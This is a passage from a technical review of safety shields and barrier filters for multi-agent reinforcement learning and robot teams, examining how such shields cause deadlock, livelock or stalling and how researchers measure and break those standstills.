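| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

The central shield shortened the journey on three maps and lengthened it slightly on one, so stalling was evidently not a lasting problem for these trained policies. Agents without a shield collided on every map.

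ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, so they gave each three-by-three block of cells its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. Regional shields were slower than the central one on every map, and they suggest that switching between shields causes delays.

Agents can also stall without a shield. When only large penalties discouraged collisions, agents using a simpler learning method gave up on reaching their targets on two of the maps.

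### What a liveness requirement would cost

A designer could also require that each agent eventually reach its goal, but the model would then have to include the map and the goals. On a 10-by-23 grid, the size of the largest of these test maps, two agents can have 854 relative positions but 52,670 pairs of absolute positions.

Solving the game need not become much harder. If each agent has to reach its goal only once, the algorithm can work backwards from the goals in a similar series of passes. If agents must reach their goals repeatedly, as in a warehouse, the algorithm needs nested passes.

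The designer would also lose the most permissive shield. A shield that lets an agent wait for up to ten steps before moving satisfies the liveness requirement, and so does one that allows a thousand. But a shield that allowed everything such shields allow, for every possible limit, would let the agent wait for ever. The designer therefore has to choose a limit, which turns the requirement into a safety property with a deadline. The shield then has to count steps, and a deadline of 50 steps increases the number of states from 52,670 to about 2.7 million.

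Sometimes no shield can enforce liveness. For example, if a person can stand on a robot's goal indefinitely, no shield can guarantee that the robot will reach it unless we assume the person will eventually move.

### Splitting a shield between agents that cannot communicate

A central shield has to collect every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this need by giving each agent its own list of permitted actions. Every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, and each agent must be able to track the shield's internal state without seeing what the others did.

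For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries adding each agent's other actions one at a time, and keeps an addition only if all the new combinations are safe and leave the shield's next state unambiguous.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (stay, stay) in the row of cells, with blue directly to the left of orange. Blue may then stay or move left, and orange may stay or move right. This allows four of the six safe joint actions but rules out the two in which both agents move in the same direction, so neither agent can follow closely behind the other. If the algorithm instead starts from (right, right), blue may do anything and orange has to move right.

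The arbitrary choice of starting action and order of additions determines which agent has what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". At a contested cell, only one agent's list includes entering the cell. This prevents the mutual blocking at the crossing, but the priority is fixed in advance. If the agent with right of way stays beside the cell, perhaps because its goal is there, the other agent can never enter.

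The decomposition keeps most of the joint actions that the central shield allows. In the grid environment, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state and the separate shields allowed 22.07, or 95 per cent as many. In a second environment, where agents have momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81, or 96 per cent. These averages include states in which the agents are far apart and the shield forbids little. The loss is greater when agents are close together, where stalling is most likely, and in the row example it is a third.

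The effect on performance was mixed. The agents earned 100 points for reaching their goals and lost 1 point for most other steps. On most of the grid maps, the average returns with central and separate shields were within a few points of each other. The largest gap was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where agents scored 80.3 with separate shields and 88.4 with a central shield. In the momentum environment, agents that could not observe speeds did better with separate shields, scoring 80.5 from random starts, compared with 70.8 with a central shield. Melcer and colleagues later suggested that this happened because a central shield may allow an action at one moment and forbid it at another based on something the agent cannot observe, which makes learning harder.

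### When agents observe different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information, a condition the 2024 method drops. No algorithm can solve the general problem in every case, so the 2024 method sometimes fails to find a shield even when one exists.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents that each choose between two actions. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The designer can make the pair safe by fixing agent 2's action and letting agent 1 adapt. Fixing agent 1's action instead would not work, because agent 2 would need to know which state it is in. The 2024 method uses a solver for logical constraints to find compatible choices of this kind for every state.

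An agent may take an action only if its list allows that action in every state that fits its observations. The less it observes, the fewer actions it can take. Melcer and colleagues tested this with agents in the dark on a six-by-six grid. Each agent sees only the neighbouring cells unless it switches on a flashlight, which works for one step and then must recharge. The shield treats standing still as unsafe, so it cannot default to "stay". The table shows average returns from random starting positions, with later rewards counting for less.

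| Recharge time (steps) | Separate shields, current observation only | With one earlier observation | With two earlier observations | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

With a recharge time of six steps, separate shields without memory reduced the return from 76.9 to −23.8. Letting the shields remember two earlier observations recovered most of the loss, because an agent that has just seen the other's position can rule out a collision for a few steps. The agents without a shield scored well but violated the safety rule five to seven times per 100 test episodes.

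On a ten-by-ten grid with fixed starting positions and a recharge time of two steps, all ten runs with memoryless shields scored exactly −49.0, while the central shield scored 55.3. The identical scores suggest that the agents kept moving until time ran out without finishing. If so, this was a livelock, and forbidding agents to stand still was not enough to produce progress.

### Two meanings of "deadlock state"

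*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) distinguishes environments with "deadlock states", in which no safe action is available, from environments without them. The car three cells from the cliff at speed 3 is in such a state because it will go over the edge whatever it does.

In a standstill, by contrast, agents have safe actions available but make no progress. Two agents that face each other in the row and never move have six safe joint actions at every step. A proof that a shield is "deadlock-free" in this sense therefore does not rule out standstill, and neither does Alshiekh and colleagues' proof for a single agent.

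The distinction matters for learned shields because the method assumes that every state has a safe action. This is usually true where agents can stop at once, but often false where they have momentum. The method needs no model of the environment and learns from the violations that occur during training. Each agent has a neural network that scores its actions from 0 to 1, and the shield permits those above 0.5. The network divides an agent's scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and is permitted.

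After an unsafe joint action, training lowers the score of the individual action that already scored lowest, so only one agent has to give up its action. This resembles the right of way in the 2022 method. The training also includes a term that discourages the shield from leaving each agent with a single action.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and on two kitchen layouts from the game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped space. Over ten trials in each setting, the number of unsafe actions fell to zero. In the kitchens, the shielded agents earned nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, and the researchers think the small gap may come from a slightly over-cautious shield. Agents trained with a large collision penalty instead of a shield learned no useful policy in the kitchens, and the researchers describe such agents as "afraid" to move at all. Unlike a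 shield computed from a correct model, a learned shield cannot guarantee safety, because it has to observe violations first.

### A local shield that keeps agents in place

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compares two shields that differ mainly in how much they forbid. Both work without communication and require the next state to be free of collisions. The strict shield permits a joint action only if the action is safe in every state in the shield's set of possible states, and it does not use the agents' observations to narrow that set. Often the only such action is to stay put. The looser shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so each branch has to cover far fewer states.

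The 2026 study first tested agents that chose at random among their permitted actions. The table gives results for four-by-four grids with nine obstacles. "View" is how many cells away an agent can see, and "no safe action" means that the shield permitted no action. The last column is the remainder.

| Agents | View | Shield | All reached targets | Collision | No safe action | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
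| 2 | – | None | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Strict | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 2 | Looser | 92.9% | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0 | Strict | 4.6% | 0% | 0% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 0 | Looser | 29.5% | 0% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 2 | Strict | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Looser | 53.3% | 0% | 2.2% | 44.5% |

With two agents and a view of two cells, the looser shield more than tripled the share of runs in which both agents reached their targets, because it prevented the collisions that would have ended most runs. The strict shield was equally safe, but about 95 per cent of its runs never finished. The table also shows both meanings of deadlock. Agents under the strict shield almost never finished, although a safe action was always available. The looser shield sometimes ran out of safe actions when the agents could see little, but far more of its runs succeeded.

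On a three-by-three grid, policies trained with the strict shield, and policies given it after training, did only slightly better than random choices behind the same shield. The looser shield gave the best results of all the options, whether the researchers used it during training or added it afterwards. The grids were tiny, but the comparison isolates the effect of the shield well because both shields prevented every collision.

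The same study shows how a designer can make a shield require progress. In one example, two agents see nothing, so no shield based on their current observations could keep them safe. The designer specifies a sequence of three joint positions that takes both agents to their targets without a collision, and the shield permits only moves that follow it. This solves the liveness problem only because the designer has already planned the route.

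### Shields that merge and split

Regional shields can leave agents waiting at borders. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, avoid fixed borders by letting shields follow the agents. At each step, an algorithm groups agents by their current state. Shields merge when their agents come together, so that one shield can check the group's joint action. They split when the agents separate, which keeps the computation small.

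In tests with four agents on each of four maps, the merging shields prevented all collisions. Agents with these shields reached their targets in fewer steps than agents with regional shields, and eventually in about as many steps as agents without any shield.

The method solves the safety game for only the next $k$ steps so that it can rebuild shields while the agents are moving. Brorholt and colleagues object that this does not guarantee safety indefinitely. With $k=1$, a shield would let the car three cells from the cliff slow to speed 2, because the car would still be on solid ground after that step, but it would fall on the next one. A larger $k$ reduces this danger but requires more computation.

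### Shields that rely on promises from other agents

Brorholt and colleagues use agreements made in advance. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which the front car drives unpredictably and the other nine each have a shield. Each shielded car observes its own speed, the speed of the car directly ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

A shield that considers one car alone cannot guarantee this, because the car behind might crash into it and stop it. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, relying in turn on a guarantee from the next car back. Each shield depends only on those behind it, so the dependencies are not circular.

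This makes the computation much faster. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. The separate shields took 6.5 seconds, and the same design works for all ten cars.

The upper limit on the gap also prevents one kind of standstill. If the front car drives away, the others have to follow, because staying behind would eventually violate the safety requirement. But the whole line may still stop if the front car does.

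The shields still allowed useful driving. The cars were scored on the sum of their gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. The best policies trained one car at a time behind the shields scored 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap, while random driving behind the same shields averaged about 80 metres. The best unshielded policy kept gaps of about 19 metres, but Brorholt and colleagues found that it risked crashing to do so.

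A line of cars suits this method because each car mainly has to respond to the one in front. Two robots that meet head-on each need the other to give way, so the designer would have to decide beforehand whose promise comes first.

### How a team gets stuck in backup mode

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends model predictive shielding to teams. In its example, a group of robots control their steering and acceleration, with braking as the backup. A robot passes the safety test if it could still brake safely to a stop after the proposed step.

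The simplest team version treats all the robots as one machine, so if one robot has to brake, they all do. The version in *MAMPS* switches robots individually:

1. Assume that every robot follows its nominal policy for the next step, and simulate that step followed by braking.
2. Switch each robot that fails the safety test to its backup policy.
3. Repeat the simulation with the new combination, because a robot that brakes may now be in another robot's way.
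4. Stop when every robot passes. If some still fail and there is nobody left to switch among them, use the backup policy for the whole team.

In the paper's example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle, so the shield makes it brake. The robot on the right would then run into the middle one, so it has to brake too. The robot on the left can carry on, whereas the simplest version of the shield would have made all three brake.

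The shield repeats the test at every step, so a robot leaves backup mode as soon as its nominal policy proposes an action that passes. The algorithm does not guarantee that this will happen. Suppose two robots are at rest facing each other, 0.4 metres farther apart than the minimum distance. Each policy proposes to accelerate forwards at 1 metre per second squared, each control step lasts half a second, and the robots brake at the same rate. A robot that accelerates for one step travels 0.125 metres and needs another 0.125 metres to stop. Together the robots would use 0.5 metres, which is more than the 0.4 metres available.

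Both robots fail the test, so the shield switches both to braking and they stay at rest. As at the crossing, deterministic policies without memory then repeat the same proposals and keep failing forever. One robot could safely have moved forwards on its own, because it needs only 0.25 metres, but the algorithm switches all failing robots to braking in the same pass.

A more thorough search could look for the combination that leaves the most robots on their nominal policies. In this case it would let one robot move, but only until less than 0.25 metres remained. After that, even one robot moving alone would fail the test, and both would again be stuck short of the minimum distance. The robots could leave backup mode only if at least one policy proposed a different action, such as accelerating more gently, reversing or steering around the other robot.

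## How often shielded teams fail to reach their goals

The examples so far show how a shield can stall a team, but not how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that shielding may lead to non-collaborative behaviour or deadlock, and cited three papers. Chuchu Fan, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote all three, as well as the 2025 paper.

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy together with its barrier function. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) introduced a method called GCBF in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, and Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) revised it in *GCBF+*. None of the three papers includes a deadlock count in its main results, so readers have to infer deadlock from how many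 agents reach their goals.

| Paper | What controls the agents in operation | What the researchers measured | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | A learned policy, with online correction of unsafe actions | Share of time spent safe, average reward | No count |
| GCBF, by Zhang and colleagues | A goal-seeking controller that gives way to a learned one | Safety, reach and success rates | Named as a limitation |
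| GCBF+, by Zhang and colleagues | One learned policy that imitates a filter | The same rates, and delay | Suggested as a reason for lower reach rates |

### A barrier function learned with the policy

In Qin and colleagues' method, each agent has a barrier function that depends on its own state and the neighbours it observes. One neural network represents this function and another represents the policy. Training penalises the policy for breaking the barrier condition and, with a smaller weight, for departing from a standard controller that steers to the goal. In operation, if the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the agent adjusts the action in small steps until the condition holds or it reaches a step limit. The method resembles a barrier filter but lacks its safety guarantee.

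Qin and colleagues tested simulated ground robots and drones. With 32 agents, their method kept both safety and reward high, while the methods they compared it with, including the team shield MAMPS, did much worse. An agent earned 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 1 point each time it entered a dangerous state. Readers can't identify a standstill from this score, because an agent that stops immediately and stays still scores 0, the same as one that reaches its goal after entering a dangerous state ten times.

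Better evidence on this method comes from the GCBF paper, in which Zhang and colleagues ran a version of it for comparison. With simulated cars that have to steer, it was at least about as safe as GCBF, but fewer cars arrived. They point out that the method does not distinguish agents that will cooperate from obstacles that will not, which can make it too cautious. They did not examine whether the cars that failed to arrive had stopped, were circling or were late.

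### A switch between two controllers

GCBF (graph control barrier function) uses a graph neural network, which can handle a changing number of neighbours, to compute a barrier value for each agent from the other agents within its sensing range and the points where its laser beams hit obstacles. The nominal policy is a standard feedback controller that steers each agent toward its goal without accounting for the other agents, so these experiments do not test a shield on a policy that has already learned to cooperate.

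A second network provides a collision-avoidance controller. At every step, each agent chooses between the two:

$$u_i = \begin{cases} u_i^{\text{nom}} & \text{if it meets the barrier condition,}\\ u_i^{\text{NN}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues later wrote in *GCBF+* that this switch "led to undesirable behavior and deadlocks in certain situations", but they did not describe the situations or give any figures. The 2023 paper is more tentative, listing the lack of cooperation between agents as a limitation that can lead to deadlocks in certain scenarios.

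The head-on example suggests how this could happen. At a nominal speed of 1 metre per second, the nominal action first violates the barrier condition when the robots are 4.24 metres apart. If the learned controller then stops the robots, the nominal action keeps failing the test, and they stay much farther apart than a barrier filter would leave them. If the learned controller backs them away, the nominal action soon passes the test again and drives them forward, so they may move back and forth in a livelock. They get past each other only if the learned controller moves them sideways.

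Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF with 16 agents and tested it with up to 1,024 in two dimensions and 4,096 in three. Their safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, which is stricter than the measure in the 2021 paper. If each of 100 agents spends 1 per cent of its time too close to another, the older measure gives 99 per cent and the newer one gives zero. The reach rate is the share of agents that reach their goals before the run ends, and the success rate is the share that do so without colliding.

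In two dimensions, success rates fell as more agents shared the same area. They also fell when the area grew with the team, because the agents then had farther to travel and met more others on the way. Team size alone evidently does not make teams stall, since the success rate never dropped below 97.1 per cent when both the density and the travel distance stayed the same. In a more realistic drone simulation under those conditions, between 99.4 and 99.7 per cent of the drones reached their goals, in teams of 16 to 128.

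In a crowded space with 128 agents and 32 obstacles, however, the success rate was 84 per cent, although the safety rate never fell below 99.12 per cent in that set of tests. Less than 1 per cent of the agents collided, so at least 15 per cent, or about 19 of the 128, stayed safe but did not arrive. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to crowding. The 15 per cent is the clearest figure in the three papers for agents that stay safe without finishing, but some of the 19 may still have been moving when time ran out.

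### Imitating the filter instead of the nominal controller

GCBF's training objective penalizes the learned controller for breaking the barrier condition and for deviating from the nominal action, even where the nominal action is unsafe. These penalties can conflict. When the robots in the head-on example are 2 metres apart, the nominal speed is 1 metre per second, but the barrier condition allows only 0.375. No output avoids both penalties, because a controller that outputs 0.375 is penalized for being 0.625 away from the nominal action, and one that outputs 1 is penalized for breaking the condition.

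The outcome therefore depends on the weight $\eta$ of the imitation term. In an example with one agent and one obstacle, Zhang and colleagues show that a small weight makes the agent too cautious and a large one makes it unsafe. GCBF+ keeps the barrier terms but changes what the policy $\pi$ has to imitate:

$$\eta\,\|\pi(x)-u^{\text{nom}}(x)\| \quad\text{becomes}\quad \eta\,\|\pi(x)-u^{\text{QP}}(x)\|.$$

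Here $u^{\text{QP}}$ is the output of a joint barrier filter for the whole team. At 2 metres, this filter outputs 0.375 for each robot. A policy with the same output satisfies both terms, apart from a small safety margin in the barrier terms. The agents need the joint filter only during training. Afterwards, each agent runs the trained policy on what it senses, without a switch or filter.

Robots can still come to a standstill even though the conflict in training disappears. When two robots face each other at the minimum distance with equal nominal speeds, the joint filter outputs zero, so a policy that imitates the filter perfectly also outputs zero. The new objective does not reward a robot for stepping aside.

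GCBF+ raised the success rate from GCBF's less than 10 per cent to more than 55 per cent for agents with complicated motion, and from about 20 to more than 95 per cent in crowded two-dimensional spaces with obstacles. These gains don't measure how many deadlocks the switch had caused, because GCBF failed mostly through collisions. Its training ignored limits on the agents' controls. GCBF+ accounts for those limits by counting a state as safe only if a simulation from it stays free of collisions for a set number of steps. GCBF+ also changed the imitation target and removed the switch, and the researchers did not test removing the switch by itself.

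### What happens as the floor fills up

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 8 agents, then tested them on teams of 8 to 1,024 without enlarging the space. For two of the five kinds of agent, the space was a floor 8 units wide, and agents had to stay at least 0.1 units apart. In a team of 8, each agent has 8 square units of floor, but in a team of 1,024, each has only a square 0.25 units wide and, on average, about a dozen others within sensing range. Every result is an average over 96 runs, from 32 random layouts and three separately trained policies.

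As agent density rose, GCBF+ remained the safest method overall, with a safety rate above 80 per cent for teams of more than 1,000, but its reach rate fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest deadlock as "one potential reason" for the decline, because GCBF+ leaves goal-reaching to the nominal controller, which cannot resolve deadlocks, and deadlocks become more frequent at higher densities. They did not check how many of the agents that failed to reach their goals in time were in deadlock.

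Two other methods kept their reach rates near 100 per cent throughout. One was InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that has no shield and penalises collisions through the reward. Its agents are also rewarded for being at their goals, which gives them a reason to leave the nominal path. With the weights for acceleration-controlled agents, each step at the goal adds 0.1 to the reward, and each step with a departure of size 1 from the nominal action subtracts 0.05. Ten steps at the goal therefore offset a detour of twenty such steps. InforMARL's safety rate dropped sharply as density rose, and Zhang and colleagues think its agents learned to resolve deadlocks in ways that made them less safe.

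At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Collisions have no physical effect in these simulations, so agents that collide keep moving. Two agents that would block each other on a real floor can drive through each other and both count as reaching their goals.

The other method with a reach rate near 100 per cent supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues call it model predictive control, but in the version they tested, each agent picks the action closest to its nominal action that keeps its predicted path safe. It is therefore a predictive shield around a goal-seeking nominal controller like the one they blame for GCBF+'s deadlocks. Its agents assume that their neighbours will keep a constant velocity, which is often wrong in a crowd, and many agents collided. They seem to have reached their goals because they failed to stay apart, not because they were better at settling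 who goes first.

With more room, GCBF+ had a success rate above 98 per cent in tests with 128 obstacles, with both 256 and 1,024 agents. In the two-dimensional version, the 1,024 agents shared a floor 32 units wide, which gave each of them 16 times as much space as in the densest test. The researchers also flew six small real drones that had to swap places across a circle, which brought them all towards the middle at once. They recorded no collisions in 32 flights. In eight further flights with large obstacles, every drone succeeded. Drones can pass above and below one another, so these flights are a milder test than a crowded floor.

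### Cautious hand-made filters

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary barrier filters with up to 256 agents. These filters use hand-written barrier functions and split the duty of avoiding collisions equally between neighbours. They are the closest match in the three papers to a standard shield on a fixed nominal policy. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the filters were about as safe as GCBF+, but their reach rates were low for all five kinds of agent and fell further as density rose. With $\alpha$ at 1, the filters let agents approach each other faster, and agents then collided because they could not brake or turn as hard as the filters required.

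A filter designed for agents with limited acceleration avoided nearly all collisions. Whenever its constraints had no solution, the agent braked as hard as it could. Reach rates with this filter were also low, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the braking. This is consistent with teams getting stuck in backup mode, but they again measured only whether agents reached their goals.

GCBF+, the learned method, was less sensitive to $\alpha$. With acceleration-controlled agents, it performed about equally well for any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10, but the reach rate fell at 0.01 and the safety rate fell at 100. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern for GCBF with simulated cars. It performed best at $\alpha = 1$, and fewer cars reached their goals at 0.01.

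Too much caution can also stop a team that has no shield. When Zhang and colleagues set InforMARL's collision penalty too high, its agents became poor at reaching their goals. The useful range for that penalty was narrower than the useful range for $\alpha$ in GCBF+.

### What a reach rate cannot show

A low reach rate can mean that agents are deadlocked, in a livelock, or slow. Each run of GCBF+ lasts 4,096 steps, or about two minutes for agents with a time step of 0.03 seconds. In a test with 1,024 acceleration-controlled agents, Zhang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent reached their goals within ten times the time the nominal controller would have needed. An agent can therefore take several times its direct travel time and still count as a success, but one that took ten times as long on a 13-second trip would run out of time and count as a failure, even if it never stopped moving.

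The results for $\alpha$ suggest that slowness accounts for part of the hand-made filters' low reach rates. For velocity-controlled robots, changing $\alpha$ does not move the deadlock positions, but it does change how long the robots take to move. In the head-on example, robots that start 4.24 metres apart close to within a centimetre of the minimum distance in about 7 seconds when $\alpha$ is 1, and in about 70 seconds when it is 0.1. A team that spends over a minute on each such encounter will still have many agents under way after two minutes. A smaller $\alpha$ might also cause more deadlocks, but a reach rate does not distinguish between the two effects.

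Running the same test for longer would help distinguish slow agents from deadlocked ones, since slow agents eventually arrive. Agents that have already arrived may also be parked around another agent's goal, leaving that agent stuck outside. In that case, the cause may be the layout of the goals rather than the shield.

Because the success rate also counts collisions as failures, subtracting it from the safety rate is more informative than using it alone. The difference is the share of agents that stayed safe but did not finish, and it gives the figure of at least 15 per cent for the crowded GCBF test. This share excludes agents that arrived only by driving through others, but it still includes slow agents.

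### A robot arm that lost little

A shield need not reduce task performance much, at least for a single machine. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) tested a barrier filter on a robot arm. The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It had to complete household tasks such as moving a dish without disturbing a nearby object. The filter kept the gripper, wrist and forearm away from that object, and the policy had not been trained with the filter.

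In simulations where the object stood still or moved in one of five ways, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. Average task success fell from 62.93 to 61.38 per cent. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that this change was not statistically significant, but they also could not establish that the two rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. Task success rose by 6.7 points when the object stood still and fell by 6.9 points when it moved 150 millimetres away and stopped.

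Agarwal and Raghunathan's averages make it possible to work out all four combinations of outcomes:

| Outcome of the episode | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
| Task completed, collision | 33.58% | 10.95% |
| Task failed, no collision | 5.03% | 22.30% |
| Task failed, collision | 32.04% | 16.32% |

With the filter on, episodes that stayed safe but failed became more than four times as common. In a separate test with objects that never moved, the reported rise was even larger, from 1.50 to 21.94 per cent. Failures with a collision fell by almost as much as failures without one rose, so total failures hardly changed. Many of the safe failures may therefore be episodes in which the policy would have failed anyway and the filter only prevented the collision. The totals do not show what happened to each episode when the filter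 was on, so it remains unclear how often the filter itself caused a failure by stalling the arm.

The filter seems to leave the policy less room for error. When Agarwal and Raghunathan sped up the policy by using a less precise calculation, task success fell by 4.17 points in one of the moving-object tests with the filter on, but did not change significantly without it. The policy also plans ten movements at a time and does not observe the filter's corrections until it plans again, which the researchers think can limit its recovery when it needs a new route. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced episodes in which the arm touched the object from 11 of 16 to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

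This result is weak evidence about teams, because the object has no goal of its own and so no second agent is waiting for the arm to give way. The filter also lets the policy's original action through when its constraints have no solution, so the arm cannot get stuck in a backup mode but loses protection at those moments. The hand-made filter that braked in the same situation had a safety rate close to 100 per cent and a low reach rate.

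### Direct counts of deadlock

Grover and colleagues observed deadlocks directly, but their experiments were designed to analyse deadlock and test a way out of it, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary operation. *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg and Zhang, 2024) studies robot teams that have to stay connected, which can get stuck among obstacles under a smooth low-level controller. It compares planners for freeing these teams by how many robots reach their goals and how long the computation takes.

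The 2026 study of local shields on tiny grids comes closest to counting how often shielded teams fail to reach their goals, because it recorded unfinished runs separately from collisions. But its detailed breakdown covers agents that moved at random, so it shows how much the shields restricted movement, not how often a trained team would stall.

Researchers could count deadlocks in the larger simulations without training anything new. Grover and colleagues' test uses only an agent's executed and nominal actions. The simulator already computes both at every step, because GCBF+'s network outputs only a correction, which the agent adds to the nominal action. Checking both actions against a small threshold, along with each agent's speed, would distinguish agents that had stopped from those still on their way.

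## Detecting and breaking a deadlock while the shield runs

A designer who cannot retrain the robots' policies can still try to free stalled robots during operation. The remedies range from a random nudge, which a robot can apply by itself, to a central controller that decides which robot gives way. They get robots moving again, and one has been proven to bring two robots to their goals, but none minimises the team's total cost.

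### Random and sideways nudges

The simplest remedy adds a small random or sideways velocity to a stalled robot's control, without the robots sharing any information. Grover and colleagues list several earlier controllers that use such nudges, but reject the approach because it lacks a formal guarantee. A nudge can break the safety rule, and the deadlock can return.

Safety depends on where the designer adds the nudge. If it is added after the filter, nothing checks it. When two robots are at the minimum distance, a random nudge to each is about as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it, and any shrinking breaks the safety rule. If the nudge is added to the nominal control, before the filter, the filter removes the unsafe part, which can be all of it. For example, three robots can stall in a triangle where the filter cancels any velocity within 30 degrees of the direction to the centre.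 A robot whose policy proposes 1 metre per second towards the centre then stays put until the sideways nudge exceeds 0.58 metres per second.

A tiny sideways nudge is enough to break a head-on deadlock between two robots, unless both move in the same direction and stay face to face. If each robot picks its own left or right at random, this happens half the time. A shared rule such as "keep right" prevents it.

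Instead of nudging the robots, Grover and colleagues let the deadlock happen and then correct it with a manoeuvre whose outcome they can prove.

### Rotating the stalled robots

Their procedure has three phases:

1. The robots run with their barrier filters as usual. A detector compares each robot's executed control and its distance from its goal with small thresholds, and declares a deadlock when the robots have almost stopped away from their goals.
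2. A separate controller takes over and rotates the robots around one another at exactly the minimum distance, until they are lined up in the same order as their goals.
3. The robots drive to their goals under their nominal controllers alone, with no filter.

The threshold matters because the robots approach the standstill gradually. In the earlier head-on example, a threshold of 5 centimetres per second would detect the deadlock about 4.3 seconds after the filters first act, when the robots are still 10 centimetres farther apart than the minimum distance. A threshold of 1 centimetre per second would detect it after 6 seconds, when they are still 2 centimetres beyond the minimum, whereas the proof assumes they are exactly at it.

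Grover and colleagues derived the rotation controller in their 2019 paper. Let $\theta$ be the direction from robot 1 to robot 2, and $\beta$ the direction from robot 1's goal to robot 2's goal. The controller sets

$$\dot\theta = -k(\theta - \beta),$$

so the robots turn quickly at first and slow down as they come into line. In a two-robot deadlock the two directions are opposite, and the robots have to make half a turn. With $k$ at 1 per second, they are within one degree of the right direction after about 5.2 seconds. The distance between them stays constant, so safety holds throughout. With a minimum distance of 1 metre, however, each robot would have to start the turn at 1.57 metres per second, and the 2022 analysis leaves out limits on speed.

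Once the robots are in line, the distance $D$ between them obeys

$$D(t) = D_G - (D_G - D_s)\,e^{-k_p t},$$

where $D_s$ is the minimum distance, $D_G$ is the distance between the goals, $k_p$ is the gain of both nominal controllers, and $t$ is the time since the third phase began. If the goals are farther apart than the minimum distance, the gap only grows. The two robots therefore cannot collide or fall back into deadlock with each other, and both converge to their goals.

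Grover and colleagues write out this proof for two robots and call the extension to three trivial. The procedure can handle three robots deadlocked in a triangle but not in a chain, and it does not handle teams of more than three. The guarantee also covers only the robots in the deadlock, because the procedure does not check for walls or other passing robots during the rotation or the final drive.

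The method needs no central computer, but the robots must share some information because the direction $\beta$ depends on both goals and the robots have to change phase together. In the experiments, the rotation brought teams of two and three real robots safely to their goals, though the paper does not give the number of trials. Each robot resumes heading for its own goal after the detour, but the method does not account for the team's priorities, so two robots share the detour equally even if one carries an urgent load.

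### An indicator that switches the remedy on

Grover and colleagues act after the robots have stopped. Reis and colleagues' controller, which rotates the function that measures progress towards the goal, acts from the start, so robots may take detours when no deadlock threatens. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, add an indicator that switches the rotation on only when robots come close to one another. (The lead author is not the Zhang behind GCBF+.)

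Each robot $i$ first computes a risk value from all $N-1$ other robots, then turns it into a number $\zeta_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_i = \phi + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(-\dot h_{ij} - \alpha h_{ij}\big), \qquad \zeta_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(R_i-c)}}.$$

The term in brackets is the barrier condition with its sign reversed. It is very negative when a pair has plenty of room and reaches zero when the two are approaching each other as fast as the condition allows. The designer sets the offset $\phi$, the threshold $c$ and the steepness $s$.

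In the head-on example, each robot approaches at 1 metre per second until the filter slows it. With $\phi = 100$, $c = 90$ and $s = 0.5$, the values are:

| Distance (m) | Risk $R_i$ | Indicator $\zeta_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 80 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 89 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 96 | 0.95 |
| 4.24 and below | 100 | 0.99 |

The indicator is nearly 1 before the filter begins to act. From 4.24 metres inwards, the filter holds the robots exactly at the limit of the barrier condition, so the indicator stops changing, even when the robots stop moving. It can therefore warn that robots are close and converging, but it can't be used to test for deadlock.

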